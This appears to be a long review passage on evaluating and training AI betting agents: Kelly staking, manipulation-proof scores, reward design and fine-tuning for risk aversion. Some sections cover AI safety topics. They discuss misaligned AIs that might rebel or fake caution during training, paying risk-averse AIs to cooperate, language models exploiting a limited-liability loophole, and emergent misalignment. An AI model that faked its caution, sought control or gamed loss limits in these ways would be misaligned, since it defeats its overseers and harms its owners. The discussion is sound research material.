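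### Choosing the benchmark and the bar

The benchmark determines what a pass means. An agent that stakes its whole bankroll on the coin multiplies it by 58 after ten heads in a row, so it easily passes against cash. The coin does have a positive expected gain, but passing doesn't show whether the agent is staking too much.

Comparing the agent with a Kelly bettor on the same tosses tests its choice of stake. Heads multiplies the all-in agent's wealth relative to the Kelly bettor's by 1.5/1.125, or 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. These factors average exactly 1, as they would for any other stake, so the all-in agent has no edge against this benchmark. Even after ten heads in a row, it is only 17.8 times ahead and still fails.

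The developer should also fix the benchmark in advance. Foster and colleagues imagine a fund that invests twice its money in the American share market from 1926 to mid-1968, growing 226-fold, then bets against the market just as heavily until 2010. If an analyst estimates the fund's link to the market over the whole period, the two halves cancel, and the early market gains look like skill. For returns adjusted for an estimated market link, *A Markov Test for Alpha* therefore uses only relative wealth at the end of a fixed test period.

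When there are many candidates, the best one needs more growth to show skill. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the required growth by the number of candidates. The best of 100 agents therefore needs 2,000-fold growth, which takes 156 periods at 5% each. Foster and colleagues put the chance that luck explains the long success of Berkshire Hathaway's shares at 0.095%. If Berkshire is the best of 500 shares, the correction raises that chance to 47.5%.

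An agent with a real but small edge may need a very long time to pass the test. One that wins 53% of its bets at even odds and stakes 6% of its money each time typically takes nearly 1,700 bets to grow its money twentyfold. Foster and colleagues speed up the test by applying it to a hypothetical version of the record in which the agent also bets borrowed money, which magnifies each gain and loss. They then subtract the cost of insuring that version against bankruptcy.

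The test needs to include the cost of insuring against the hidden loss. Without it, an imitator that doubled its gains to 10% would pass after 32 periods, and 21% of imitators survive that long. Fair insurance would bring the gain back down to 5%. For widely traded shares, option prices show roughly what this insurance costs. But nobody quotes a price for insuring against a private AI agent's hidden losses, so its owner will usually have to use the slower test.

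### Scores that are hard to manipulate

Developers often need to rank agents as well as pass or fail them. The Sharpe ratio is a poor score for ranking agents that set their own stakes. In the coin bet, a larger stake raises the average gain and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.11 per round at every stake.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, start from the observation that someone judged by a measure has an incentive to game it. Selling options is one way to raise a Sharpe ratio. Another is to take more risk after a poor start and less after a good one. Ingersoll, Welch and their co-authors (2007) find in the published version that gaming can work even when trading costs are high. Their alternative averages a utility function over the returns:

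score = 1/(1 − ρ) × ln[ (1/T) Σ mₜ^(1 − ρ) ].

Here mₜ is the multiplier of the bankroll in period t, divided by that of a safe asset, and ρ sets how heavily the score penalises losses. As ρ approaches 1, the score becomes the growth rate relative to the safe asset. With ρ = 3 and a safe asset that pays nothing, the coin gives:

| Stake fraction | Sharpe ratio per round | Growth per round | Score with ρ = 3 |
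|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.11 | +0.5% | +0.2% |
| 25% | 0.11 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| 100% | 0.11 | −5.1% | −21% |

Each period enters the average separately, so an agent can't improve its expected score by changing its risk in response to its earlier results. Extra variation without extra return lowers the score. The developer has to choose ρ, and the choice matters. In the table, an agent scored by growth rate would choose to stake 25%, but with ρ = 3 that stake scores worse than not betting.

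The score still can't include a loss that isn't in the data. After twelve gains of 5%, the imitator scores 5% a period for every value of ρ, the same as an agent that earns 5% safely. One total loss would make the score minus infinity. The imitator's score would be terrible if it were averaged over all possible outcomes, but the developer can calculate it only from the outcomes that occurred.

A developer can add a suspected loss by hand. For example, an agent that has gained 1% in each of 300 rounds has a score of +1.0% with ρ = 3. By the rule of three, those results can't rule out a 1% chance per round of some large loss. If the developer enters a 50% loss at that rate, the score falls to −0.5%. The developer has to estimate the size of the loss from what the agent holds and could do, not from its results.

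### What to inspect besides returns

A developer should first check the agent's positions. According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), postponed bonuses and clawbacks can't stop managers from gaming their pay unless the managers also disclose their positions and strategies. A developer can require this disclosure from an AI agent more easily than an investor can from a hedge fund. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a trading framework that stores every run with its settings and keeps unalterable snapshots of the agent's holdings. With such records, a developer can count the trials and see which contracts the agent had sold during a profitable month.

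For each position, the developer can then calculate the worst plausible loss. The seller of the option in Econbrowser's example has earned $750 and stands to lose $15,000 if the index falls by 20%. An agent with $10,000 can't afford to sell even one such option, however many times it has done so successfully. This risk may not show up in summary figures. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), a study of the reports that American hedge funds file with regulators, finds that funds with the same reported figures can have a wide range of actual risks if they hold options.

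Lo warns that even a full list of positions may not reveal the risk. In a second hypothetical fund, the manager sells no options and trades only 500 different stocks. When the price of one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The trades follow a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of having sold a put option, although they look like bargain hunting. The risk depends on what the fund will do if the price keeps falling, and a list of its current holdings doesn't show that.

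Simulated shocks can reveal an agent's exposure to losses that have not happened yet. The developer gives a copy of the agent a series of falling prices and records what it buys, how much it borrows and what it has left. Some evidence from human managers suggests that such exercises are useful. Cassar and Gerakos found that hedge fund managers who used stress tests and estimates of their likely worst losses predicted more accurately how their funds would do in a falling share market. Funds with formal risk models also did better in the worst months of 2008, though this may be because careful managers are more likely to use such models.

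A shock should hit several positions at once. In Lo's example, two funds have unrelated returns except in a crisis, which moves both together and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any period. If the crisis has ten times the variance of their ordinary returns, the correlation between the funds is 0.91 during a crisis but only 0.01 overall. A developer who bases the shocks on the correlations in the agent's record would therefore test each position almost separately and miss the case in which they all lose money together.

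## Choosing the reward an agent is trained on

Developers can use scores and stress tests to evaluate an existing agent, but to retrain one they must also choose its reward. If ruin barely lowers the reward, training can produce an agent that is often ruined.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish:

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

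If the reward is the change in the bankroll in dollars, the rewards add up to the final bankroll minus the starting one. Training then aims to maximize the ensemble average of the final bankroll. For the coin flip that adds 50% to the stake or takes 40% of it, the best policy by that measure is to stake everything.

### Training on the coin

Real algorithms learn from a limited number of runs, so they might miss the rare lucky ones that make this policy look good. To find out, Baumann and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent could stake any share of its bankroll. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from $100:

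| Reward during training | Median final bankroll | Mean final bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| change in dollars | $0.00025 | $115 |
| change in the logarithm of the bankroll | $5,645 | $15,883 |
| change in a transformation learned from data | $17,517 | $956,884 |
| exponential utility, risk-averse | $100 (staked nothing) | $100 |

The policy trained on dollars stopped short of staking everything, but its median bankroll still shrank by about 1.3% a round. Enormous wins in some of the 100,000 training episodes taught the agent to value large stakes.

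In this test, the dollar-trained policy also had a lower mean than the log-trained one, even though it was trained to maximise the mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its mean rose to about $48,000, because the larger test included some of the rare runs that end in a fortune.

Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises the long-run reward per round, also leads an agent to stake everything. Baumann and colleagues explain in their 2026 review that this happens because the method averages over possible outcomes before letting the number of rounds grow.

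### Rewarding growth

The simplest repair is to reward the change in the logarithm of the bankroll:

rₜ = ln(bankroll after round t / bankroll before it).

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the starting one, so maximising their expected sum maximises the growth rate. *KellyBench* (2026) uses the same reward. The developer needs to know that results compound and what the bankroll was before and after each round, but not the odds.

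The log-trained policy's median of $5,645 is well below the roughly $50,000 that a constant 25% stake gives. It is closer to the result of staking 10%, so training found a profitable stake but not the best one. Some training runs got stuck at a stake of zero.

A logarithmic reward is minus infinity when the bankroll reaches zero. In theory, this rules out any bet that could lose everything, but a single infinite reward breaks the training calculation, so developers bound the reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) put such a bound on a Kelly-derived objective for training a language model.

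The bound sets the price of ruin. Suppose the developer counts any bankroll below $1 as $1, and an agent with $100 can take a bet that adds 5% to its bankroll 99% of the time and otherwise takes everything. Ruin costs ln(1/100) = −4.6, and the average reward is

0.99 × 0.049 − 0.01 × 4.6 = +0.002,

so the agent accepts. If the developer puts the bound at one cent instead, ruin costs −9.2, the average reward is −0.04, and the agent refuses.

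### Learning the transformation from results

A developer may not know whether results compound. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate a suitable transformation from the results themselves. They look for one that makes the changes about equally variable at every bankroll:

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u),

where v(u) is the variance of the next change when the bankroll is u. The agent's reward is then the change in h.

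For the all-in coin, the next change is +0.5u or −0.4u. Its standard deviation is 0.45u, so h(x) = ln(x)/0.45, which is the logarithm times a constant. If the coin instead adds $50 or takes $40 whatever the bankroll, the standard deviation is always $45, and h(x) = x/45, which is dollars on another scale. The method can therefore find the right measure in both cases without anyone specifying whether the payoffs scale with the bankroll.

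In the experiment, a single all-in run was enough to learn the transformation. The logarithm is exactly right for this coin. The learned transformation's higher median in the table doesn't show that it is better, because results varied between training runs. Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two standard control tasks. It helped slightly with balancing a pole on a cart. In the other task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and only the agent trained on transformed rewards still succeeded after the researchers lengthened part of the arm.

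The method needs a full run of results before it can update the agent, and it assumes that the variability depends only on the total so far. It also offers no special protection against ruin, because a large loss that hasn't happened yet adds nothing to the estimated variance, and a run that never came near zero gives little information about what h should be there.

### Adding a geometric mean

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual objective and add a term for long-run growth:

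(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × growth term.

Here λ ranges from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1. To estimate the growth term, the method adds up the rewards over a window of N steps, takes the N-th root of the total's absolute value, and restores the total's sign.

Every positive λ tested did better than ordinary training in simulations of a lunar lander, and most did better on the pole-balancing task. According to the 2026 review, the method learns a winning policy on the coin with λ = 1.

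The root is a worrying choice when rare, large losses are possible, because it shrinks them as much as it shrinks large gains. With N = 2, consider a window that has a 95% chance of gaining $1 and a 5% chance of losing $25. Its expected value is −$0.30, but the average after taking square roots is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.70. A logarithm would instead magnify a loss that takes most of the bankroll.

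Sheng and Baumann's theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Ruin breaks that assumption because the agent cannot recover from it.

### Repeating the bet within an episode

Baumann and colleagues describe another approach that keeps the reward unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice many times in one episode, carrying its winnings forward. Suppose the agent can refuse the coin toss or stake everything on it. An agent that maximises the expected result of one toss will bet as long as the chance of tails is below 56%, while one that maximises growth will bet only below 44%. In the experiments they review, training on repeated rounds moved agents from the threshold that maximises the expected result of one round to the one that maximises growth.

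This works because, in long episodes, the enormous wins become too rare for the agent to encounter, even though betting everything still gives the highest expected dollar total. A developer who uses this method is therefore relying on those wins not appearing in training, and the dollar-trained PPO agent shows that 100,000 episodes can contain enough of them to matter.

### Exponential utility

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often uses exponential utility, like the risk-averse agent with a constant of 0.01 in the first section. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

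u(x) = (1 − e^(−βx)) / β,

where a positive β makes the agent risk-averse. Maximising its expected value is roughly the same as maximising the average reward minus β/2 times its variance, if β is small.

Unlike the logarithm, this utility is finite at zero and is also defined for debts. It has no special penalty for ruin, but it penalizes debt heavily. With β = 0.01 and x in dollars, the utility is 0 for a bankroll of zero, about +99 for $500, and about −14,700 for a debt of $500.

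The developer has to match β to the amounts at stake. The best stake on the coin falls from about $25 with β = 0.01 to 25 cents with β = 1, which is hard to tell from zero when the agent has $100. This may be part of why the risk-averse agents trained by Baumann and colleagues staked nothing. The researchers' own explanation is that exponential utility suits rewards whose total grows more and more slowly, while a bankroll bet on the coin compounds.

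Exponentials also cause numerical problems. With β = 0.01 and a bankroll of $10,000, the calculation involves e^(−100), which is close to the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained agents on a pole-balancing task with four settings of the risk parameter. Training directly on the exponentials found the best policy for only one setting. Their method, which does most of the calculation in logarithms and limits the size of each update, found the best policy for all four.

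### Penalising the worst runs

A developer who cares mainly about bad outcomes can train the agent directly on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result of the worst share α of runs, such as the worst 5%.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, tested this with a betting game. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets at even odds, each with an 80% chance of winning. For an agent that stakes the same fraction every time, the choice of objective matters a lot:

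| Stake fraction | Average final tokens | Average of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 25% | 37 | 17.2 |
| 62.5% (close to Kelly) | 108 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 268 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its expected tokens bets everything and goes broke 74% of the time. An agent that maximises the average of the worst fifth of its outcomes, a measure called CVaR, should bet, but much less than the Kelly fraction. But when Mead and colleagues trained an agent with the standard CVaR method, it learned to bet nothing.

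The standard method collects a batch of runs and learns only from the worst fraction α of them. With α = 5%, it throws away 95% of the data. It also can't learn from an agent's successes, a problem that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". If all the worst runs end equally badly, for example because the agent goes broke in each one, the method gets no signal about how to improve.

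Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its total reward. The agent then gains nothing from reward above the cap, but it can still learn how to turn a bad run into a good one. If the cap is set correctly, the best policy is the same as for CVaR. In the betting game, capping did better than both versions of CVaR training that they tried. The correct cap isn't known beforehand, so they estimate it during training. In a maze task, the final policy depended heavily on the lowest cap they allowed.

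In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) instead add a term based on the quantiles of the worst results, which can use all the runs. They also point out that CVaR for a whole run doesn't break down into separate targets for each step. The best choice generally depends on how much the agent has already won or lost, so the agent may need that running total as an input.

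These methods don't require the odds, but they do need enough bad runs to learn from. They count a bankroll of zero as one more bad result, and a small enough chance of it can be acceptable. Suppose an episode gains $30 with a 99% chance and otherwise loses the agent's whole $100. The worst 5% of episodes average

(0.01 × −$100 + 0.04 × $30) / 0.05 = +$4,

so an agent trained with α = 5% prefers this to doing nothing. If it later faces 100 such episodes with no fresh money after a total loss, it has a 63% chance of ruin.

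### When the agent's loss stops at its budget

A reward can also go wrong by leaving out part of the loss. An agent has limited liability when its own loss stops at its bankroll and someone else bears the rest. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make an agent reckless even if nobody gave it a preference for risk.

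As in the survival bandit problem, the agent must stop when its budget b reaches zero. If an outcome has reward R, the agent only experiences

max(−b, R).

Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. The user may be satisfied (+10), neutral (+1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). With one answer left to give and a budget of 10, the assistant compares three choices:

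| Answer | Possible rewards | True expected reward | What the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant can lose only 10, so it treats −20 and −100 as the same loss and picks the answer less likely to cause a loss. With one round left, it prefers the extreme answer whenever its budget is below 50.

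Raising the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help. If the developer changes it from −100 to −1,000, the true expected reward of the extreme answer drops to −40.5, but the agent still counts that reward as 9.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that rewarding a different outcome can work if some other action never leads to the same outcomes as the reckless one. Here, if the developer added a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction, the assistant would ask for more detail. That avoids the disaster but gives up the moderate answer, which is worth more to the user.

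The result about penalties depends on capping the loss at the budget before calculating the reward. A developer who controls the training environment can count the full loss of 100 instead. The extreme answer then scores 4.5 and the moderate one 7, so the agent chooses correctly in the last round.

### Short horizons and long ones

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a large enough budget makes the agent risk-neutral, while a small budget makes it risk-seeking near the end and protective of its survival when it has a long future. A small budget can make the agent cautious when many rounds remain because it would lose all its later rewards if it were ruined.

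The assistant example shows roughly how many rounds must remain for caution to be worthwhile. With a budget of 10, the assistant needs 11 requests for more detail before it can survive one bad reaction to a moderate answer. Each request earns 1 point instead of 7, so the assistant gives up about 66 points. One extreme answer avoids most of that wait but lowers expected later rewards by 5%, or about 0.35 points for each remaining round. The two losses are equal at roughly 190 rounds. This is consistent with what Jarne Ornia and colleagues found, which is that the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

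An agent trained for short tasks may therefore be too bold for an owner who wants it to last. The owner can also lose money on a plan that looks profitable to the agent. In another example, the agent starts with $1 and can take either a sure $1 or an even chance of winning or losing $10. With three rounds to play, its best plan starts with the gamble. The agent's expected final bankroll is $6.88, but an owner who has to pay its debts can expect only $1.25. Taking the sure dollar each time would leave the owner with $4.

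Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to several language models and told them to maximise expected returns. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all took the gamble first when there were three rounds, and the sure dollar first when there were ten. When told to answer quickly without thinking, they took the sure dollar even with three rounds. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, took the sure dollar in both versions.

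The models that reasoned more were therefore better at finding the gap in the rules. The test used a handful of prompts on models that are now old, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The prompt also didn't specify who would pay the rest of a $10 loss. Still, a developer shouldn't expect a more capable agent to ignore a loss limit that makes gambling profitable.

### Setting up the training episodes

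Training software usually gives a ruined agent a new bankroll and starts again. Suppose an agent trains on single bets at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, and gets a fresh $100 for each one. Staking everything earns an average of $20 a bet, while staking the Kelly fraction of 20% earns $4. But if the agent gets no fresh money after release and keeps staking everything, it has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten bets.

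Longer episodes don't fix this if the reward is in dollars. Over ten bets, with zeros for the rounds after ruin, the all-in agent still averages $619, compared with $148 for the Kelly agent. The developer has to change the reward as well, for example to the logarithm with a low bound. For the delivery robot, whose results don't compound, zeros for the missed trips are enough.

Episode length matters less in the coin bet with a log reward, because the best stake is 25% whether the episode lasts one round or a thousand. In problems like the assistant's, the developer should match the training horizon to the period the owner cares about.

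The discount factor can shorten that horizon without anyone noticing. It multiplies each reward by a number slightly below 1 for every round the agent has to wait. With a factor of 0.99, which Mead and colleagues use in all their experiments, an endless series of rewards counts as much as 100 rounds without discounting. An assistant trained this way would count the loss from risking its future as about 35 points, less than the 66 it would lose by being patient, so it would gamble no matter how long its job actually lasted.

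An agent that can tell when an episode is about to end may also learn to gamble in the last rounds. If its real job has no fixed end, the developer can hide the number of rounds left and end episodes at random. A 1% chance of ending after each round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, so episodes still have to be long enough on average.

Finally, the reward should count losses that fall on other people. If an agent with $10 in its account loses $100, the developer should record a loss of $100. A log reward is undefined for a negative bankroll, but the developer can apply it to all of the owner's money. For an owner with $10,000, a $100 loss then has a reward of −0.01 and a $1,000 loss has a reward of −0.105. If a hundred agents may all lose $100 on the same bet, the developer has to calculate the reward from their combined loss. If the rewards were calculated separately for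 each agent, they would add up to only about −1, even though the owner had lost everything.

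## Training a risk attitude directly instead of through results

A developer can also decide how cautious the agent should be and train it to choose accordingly. If the target is to stake 25% on the coin, training rewards the agent for staking 25% and corrects it for staking everything, whichever way the coin lands. The agent then can't learn to be reckless from a lucky toss. But someone has to choose the target, and the training has to carry over to bets the agent never practised.

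### Whose attitude the agent should have

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast proxy agents, which represent their users and copy the users' attitudes to risk, with off-the-shelf tools, whose developers choose the tools' attitudes to risk or at least keep them within limits. Users then choose among these tools.

An assistant that writes emails in someone's name should behave roughly as that person would, so the proxy model suits it. With money, copying the user can work against the user's interests. People who make every retirement decision cautiously will very probably end up with much less than they could have, so advisers offer them ready-made packages. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one broker's illustration, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with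 a maximum loss of 44%. The menu has no all-share portfolio, which limits the risk that even the boldest customer can take.

The proxy model also needs good evidence of the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against relying on choices between hypothetical gambles, because people avoid risk more when real money is at stake, and two versions of the test can rank the same people differently. In many contexts, a broad question works better, such as asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, answers to this question gave a fairly reliable picture of people's general willingness to take risks.

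Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using an answer such as 7 out of 10, which doesn't translate into a stake fraction, to place the user in one of five bands. Each band has its own ready-made agent, which they suggest then adjusting within a single area such as travel or investment. They lean towards the tool model, partly because developers share responsibility for what a reckless user's agent does.

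The tool model seems even more attractive for an agent that bets. The menu could offer quarter, half and full Kelly and leave out anything higher, which would be overbetting. A user who answered 10 would then get full Kelly.

### Making AIs cautious about their own resources

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing time, but for a different reason. They worry that misaligned AIs, which have goals their developers didn't intend, might try to seize control to pursue those goals. They suggest paying AIs to cooperate, with risk aversion making modest payments enough.

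The attitude they recommend is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its expected future payments, and α sets how cautious the AI is. With α = 0.01 per dollar, this gives the same choices as the utility function in the first section, because adding 1 to every utility doesn't change how the options rank.

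"Constant absolute" means that the AI's attitude to a bet of a given size in dollars doesn't depend on how rich it is. An extra $1,000 in every outcome multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same number, so the AI ranks its options the same way.

Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid x dollars. Utility can't exceed 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. The expected utility of cooperating is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is above 100 ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half of all the resources in the universe.

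Thornley and MacAskill argue that this target is easy to hit because many levels of caution would work. An AI with an α of 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about bets of $1,000, but it would still cooperate for an offer of about $3.94 million. An AI can also be too cautious to cooperate. At α = 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, though at α = 0.01 it would cooperate.

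Choices between gambles are also easy to grade, because the trainer can calculate the right answer from the gambles alone, without knowing how much the AI already has or expects to earn.

The same property makes CARA a poor rule for managing a bankroll, because the stake doesn't shrink as the money runs out. CARA can also make an agent too timid when a bet repeats. With α = 0.01, the agent considers one toss with a $100 stake as bad as losing $4.80. The values of independent bets add up under CARA, so the agent considers a hundred such tosses as bad as losing $480, although their expected gain is $500. Thornley and MacAskill count this as an advantage, because an AI can't persuade itself to take bold bets by imagining many repetitions, but an owner who wants the bankroll to grow may disagree.

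### Would cautious AIs be useful, and would the caution be real?

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI this cautious could still be useful for jobs that involve risk. They say the caution applies to the AI's own resources, and the way humans pay it can give it a different attitude to risking theirs. Hedge funds similarly use bonuses to encourage traders who are careful with their own savings to take more risk with the fund's money.

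One payment rule that achieves this is easy to work out. The owner scores the agent's work from 0 to just under 1 and pays it

−100 ln(1 − score) dollars.

A score of 0.5 earns $69 and a score of 0.9 earns $230. If the agent has α = 0.01 and starts with nothing, its utility equals its score, so it will try to maximise its expected score.

That answers the worry about usefulness, but it also means the agent's caution doesn't protect the owner. If the score is proportional to the owner's final bankroll in dollars, an agent that is extremely careful with its own money will still stake all of the owner's money on the coin. The owner has to choose a better score, such as one based on the logarithm of the bankroll.

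Paying for good work also requires someone to recognise it. For work that is hard to judge, such as safety research, Thornley and MacAskill suggest audits, criticism by other AIs, and delaying payment until humans can evaluate the results.

A more troubling possibility is that the AI fakes its caution. An AI that wants enormous resources and knows it is in training could choose cautiously until its developers release it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such AIs may well emerge despite this training, but they think the training makes them less likely. The AI can have strange goals as long as it pursues them cautiously, so the training doesn't have to instil one exact goal. Caution is also a simple attitude, so the AI may learn it before it knows enough to deceive anyone. They cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues used only 32 examples to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between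 gambles and describe itself as cautious.

This shows that the behaviour is easy to teach, but not that the attitude is sincere. Since it took 32 examples to teach, the behaviour may also be easy to undo.

Caution might also delay a rebellion without preventing it. An AI that is almost certain to win has no reason to accept a less certain payment, so the proposal stops working once AIs become powerful enough. Thornley and MacAskill answer that weaker AIs will probably come first, and that humans could pay them to reveal their misalignment and help make later AIs safe. The value of the delay depends on whether that help arrives in time. A failed early rebellion might be a more convincing warning than a paid confession, but preferring AIs that rebel early would mean accepting a real risk that one of them succeeds.

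### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

Instructions can push a model's risk attitude in the intended direction without setting it precisely. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports how six small models answered a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with a prompt that encouraged risk and 16 with one that encouraged caution.

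The researchers tried to set a precise level of risk appetite by giving the models examples. In the prompt, they included up to 40 choices that fit a target utility function and asked the models to choose in the same way. The models matched the target no better with more examples.

Fine-tuning worked much better. One target was logarithmic utility, the attitude behind Kelly betting. With supervised fine-tuning, the six models matched 78% to 86% of the target's choices on new questions. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, they matched 85% to 92%. The highest possible match was about 94%, because the target's choices were partly random. When the questions offered four options instead of two, the DPO models matched 73% to 79%, against a maximum of 86%.

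These scores don't show that a model has learned Kelly betting. The questions gave prizes and probabilities but no bankroll, so a model could answer them all correctly without learning to stake less when it has less.

A developer who wants to offer several levels of caution may not need a separate model for each. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model that takes the desired level as an input, so users can change it without retraining. In that paper, risk means how badly the model's worst answers score, not how much money it might lose, but the same approach might work for a range of betting agents.

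### From small prizes to enormous ones

Training with real money has to use small sums, but an agent may later face much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at small stakes carries over to large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B towards a CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) target on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it gambles for astronomical amounts of resources. Each of these included a "cooperate" option with a smaller but more likely gain.

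| Method | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| no training | 2% |
| supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| supervised fine-tuning that includes tied options | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) | 39% |

The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. This is impressive given how different the test was from the training, but Zhang and colleagues say the result isn't consistent enough for a reliable safeguard. For example, if a model turns down the safe option 30% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it has only about a 3% chance of making ten safe choices in a row.

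High stakes also make the right answer simpler. With α = 0.01, a gain of $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1, so when every prize is much larger than that, the agent only has to compare probabilities. A model could pass by picking the likelier gain without learning how much caution is appropriate at ordinary stakes.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model, which scores answers instead of making choices. It scored suitably cautious reasoning higher than reasoning that was too bold or too timid 99.6% of the time. Comparing finished answers is easier than producing one, but the result suggests that developers could use such a model to check another agent's reasoning.

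### Describing a character instead of drilling answers

Models trained on worked answers may learn the format of the test along with the attitude. Dhoot and colleagues tried to avoid this by writing a constitution, a short list of statements about what kind of agent the model is. One version describes the model as risk-averse about the resources it controls, but not timid and still willing to take plainly good bets. Every version also specifies CARA with α = 0.01.

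The training works as follows:

1. The model writes answers to open-ended situations, taken from a set of 960 that covers areas such as personal finance, computing budgets and charity.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to write each word.
3. Training moves the model towards the copy's probabilities, until it behaves as though the constitution were always there.

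Dhoot and colleagues did this with 12 constitutions and four models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They left out questions with a menu of options and numerical probabilities, the format of Zhang and colleagues' test. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on that format, using up to 1,000 worked answers.

On the original test, the character-trained models were competitive with the others on money gambles. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or asking the model to act through a software tool. With the best constitution, the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. For the Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well as character training or better.

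Picking the best of 12 constitutions makes the method look better than it is, though a gap of more than 30 percentage points is too large to be mostly luck. The training also failed in ways that matter to anyone with money at risk. When the researchers removed the menu and asked the models to divide a budget freely, those trained on worked answers often put all of it into the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question where the right choice was close.

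On all four models, statements about what the model is like worked better than procedures for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models barely changed until they had trained on more than about two million tokens (words or parts of words), so a short trial could have made the method look ineffective.

All four models also followed the constitution well when it was only in the prompt. This is consistent with the failed attempt to teach by example, because the constitution states the attitude outright, while the earlier prompts left the models to infer it from choices. The reason to train the model on the constitution is that a constitution in the prompt has no effect once someone removes it.

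A high score on this test doesn't mean that an agent avoids ruin. In one question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it chooses fails, the model loses the whole $70,000. The correct answer is the first gamble, which still has a 14% chance of emptying the account. An agent with this level of risk aversion should decline both gambles if it can.

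The caution also carried over unevenly in the Gemma models, strongly to computing time but more weakly to a user's money. An owner who wants the agent to protect a client's money should therefore describe and train that caution explicitly.

### Side effects in both directions

Character training barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test. But it strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards over larger, later ones. That could undermine the purpose of the training, because an agent that gives little weight to the future also gives little weight to the rounds it would miss by going broke. This result comes from questionnaires, so it may not predict what the agents do with a bankroll.

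Training for other purposes can also change risk appetite. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its risk appetite. They warn that such training can discourage worthwhile risks as well as bad ones.

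Training a model to be reckless can have much worse effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on risky financial advice led to harmful behaviour in areas unrelated to finance. Betley and colleagues had already found the same kind of effect after training models to write insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment.

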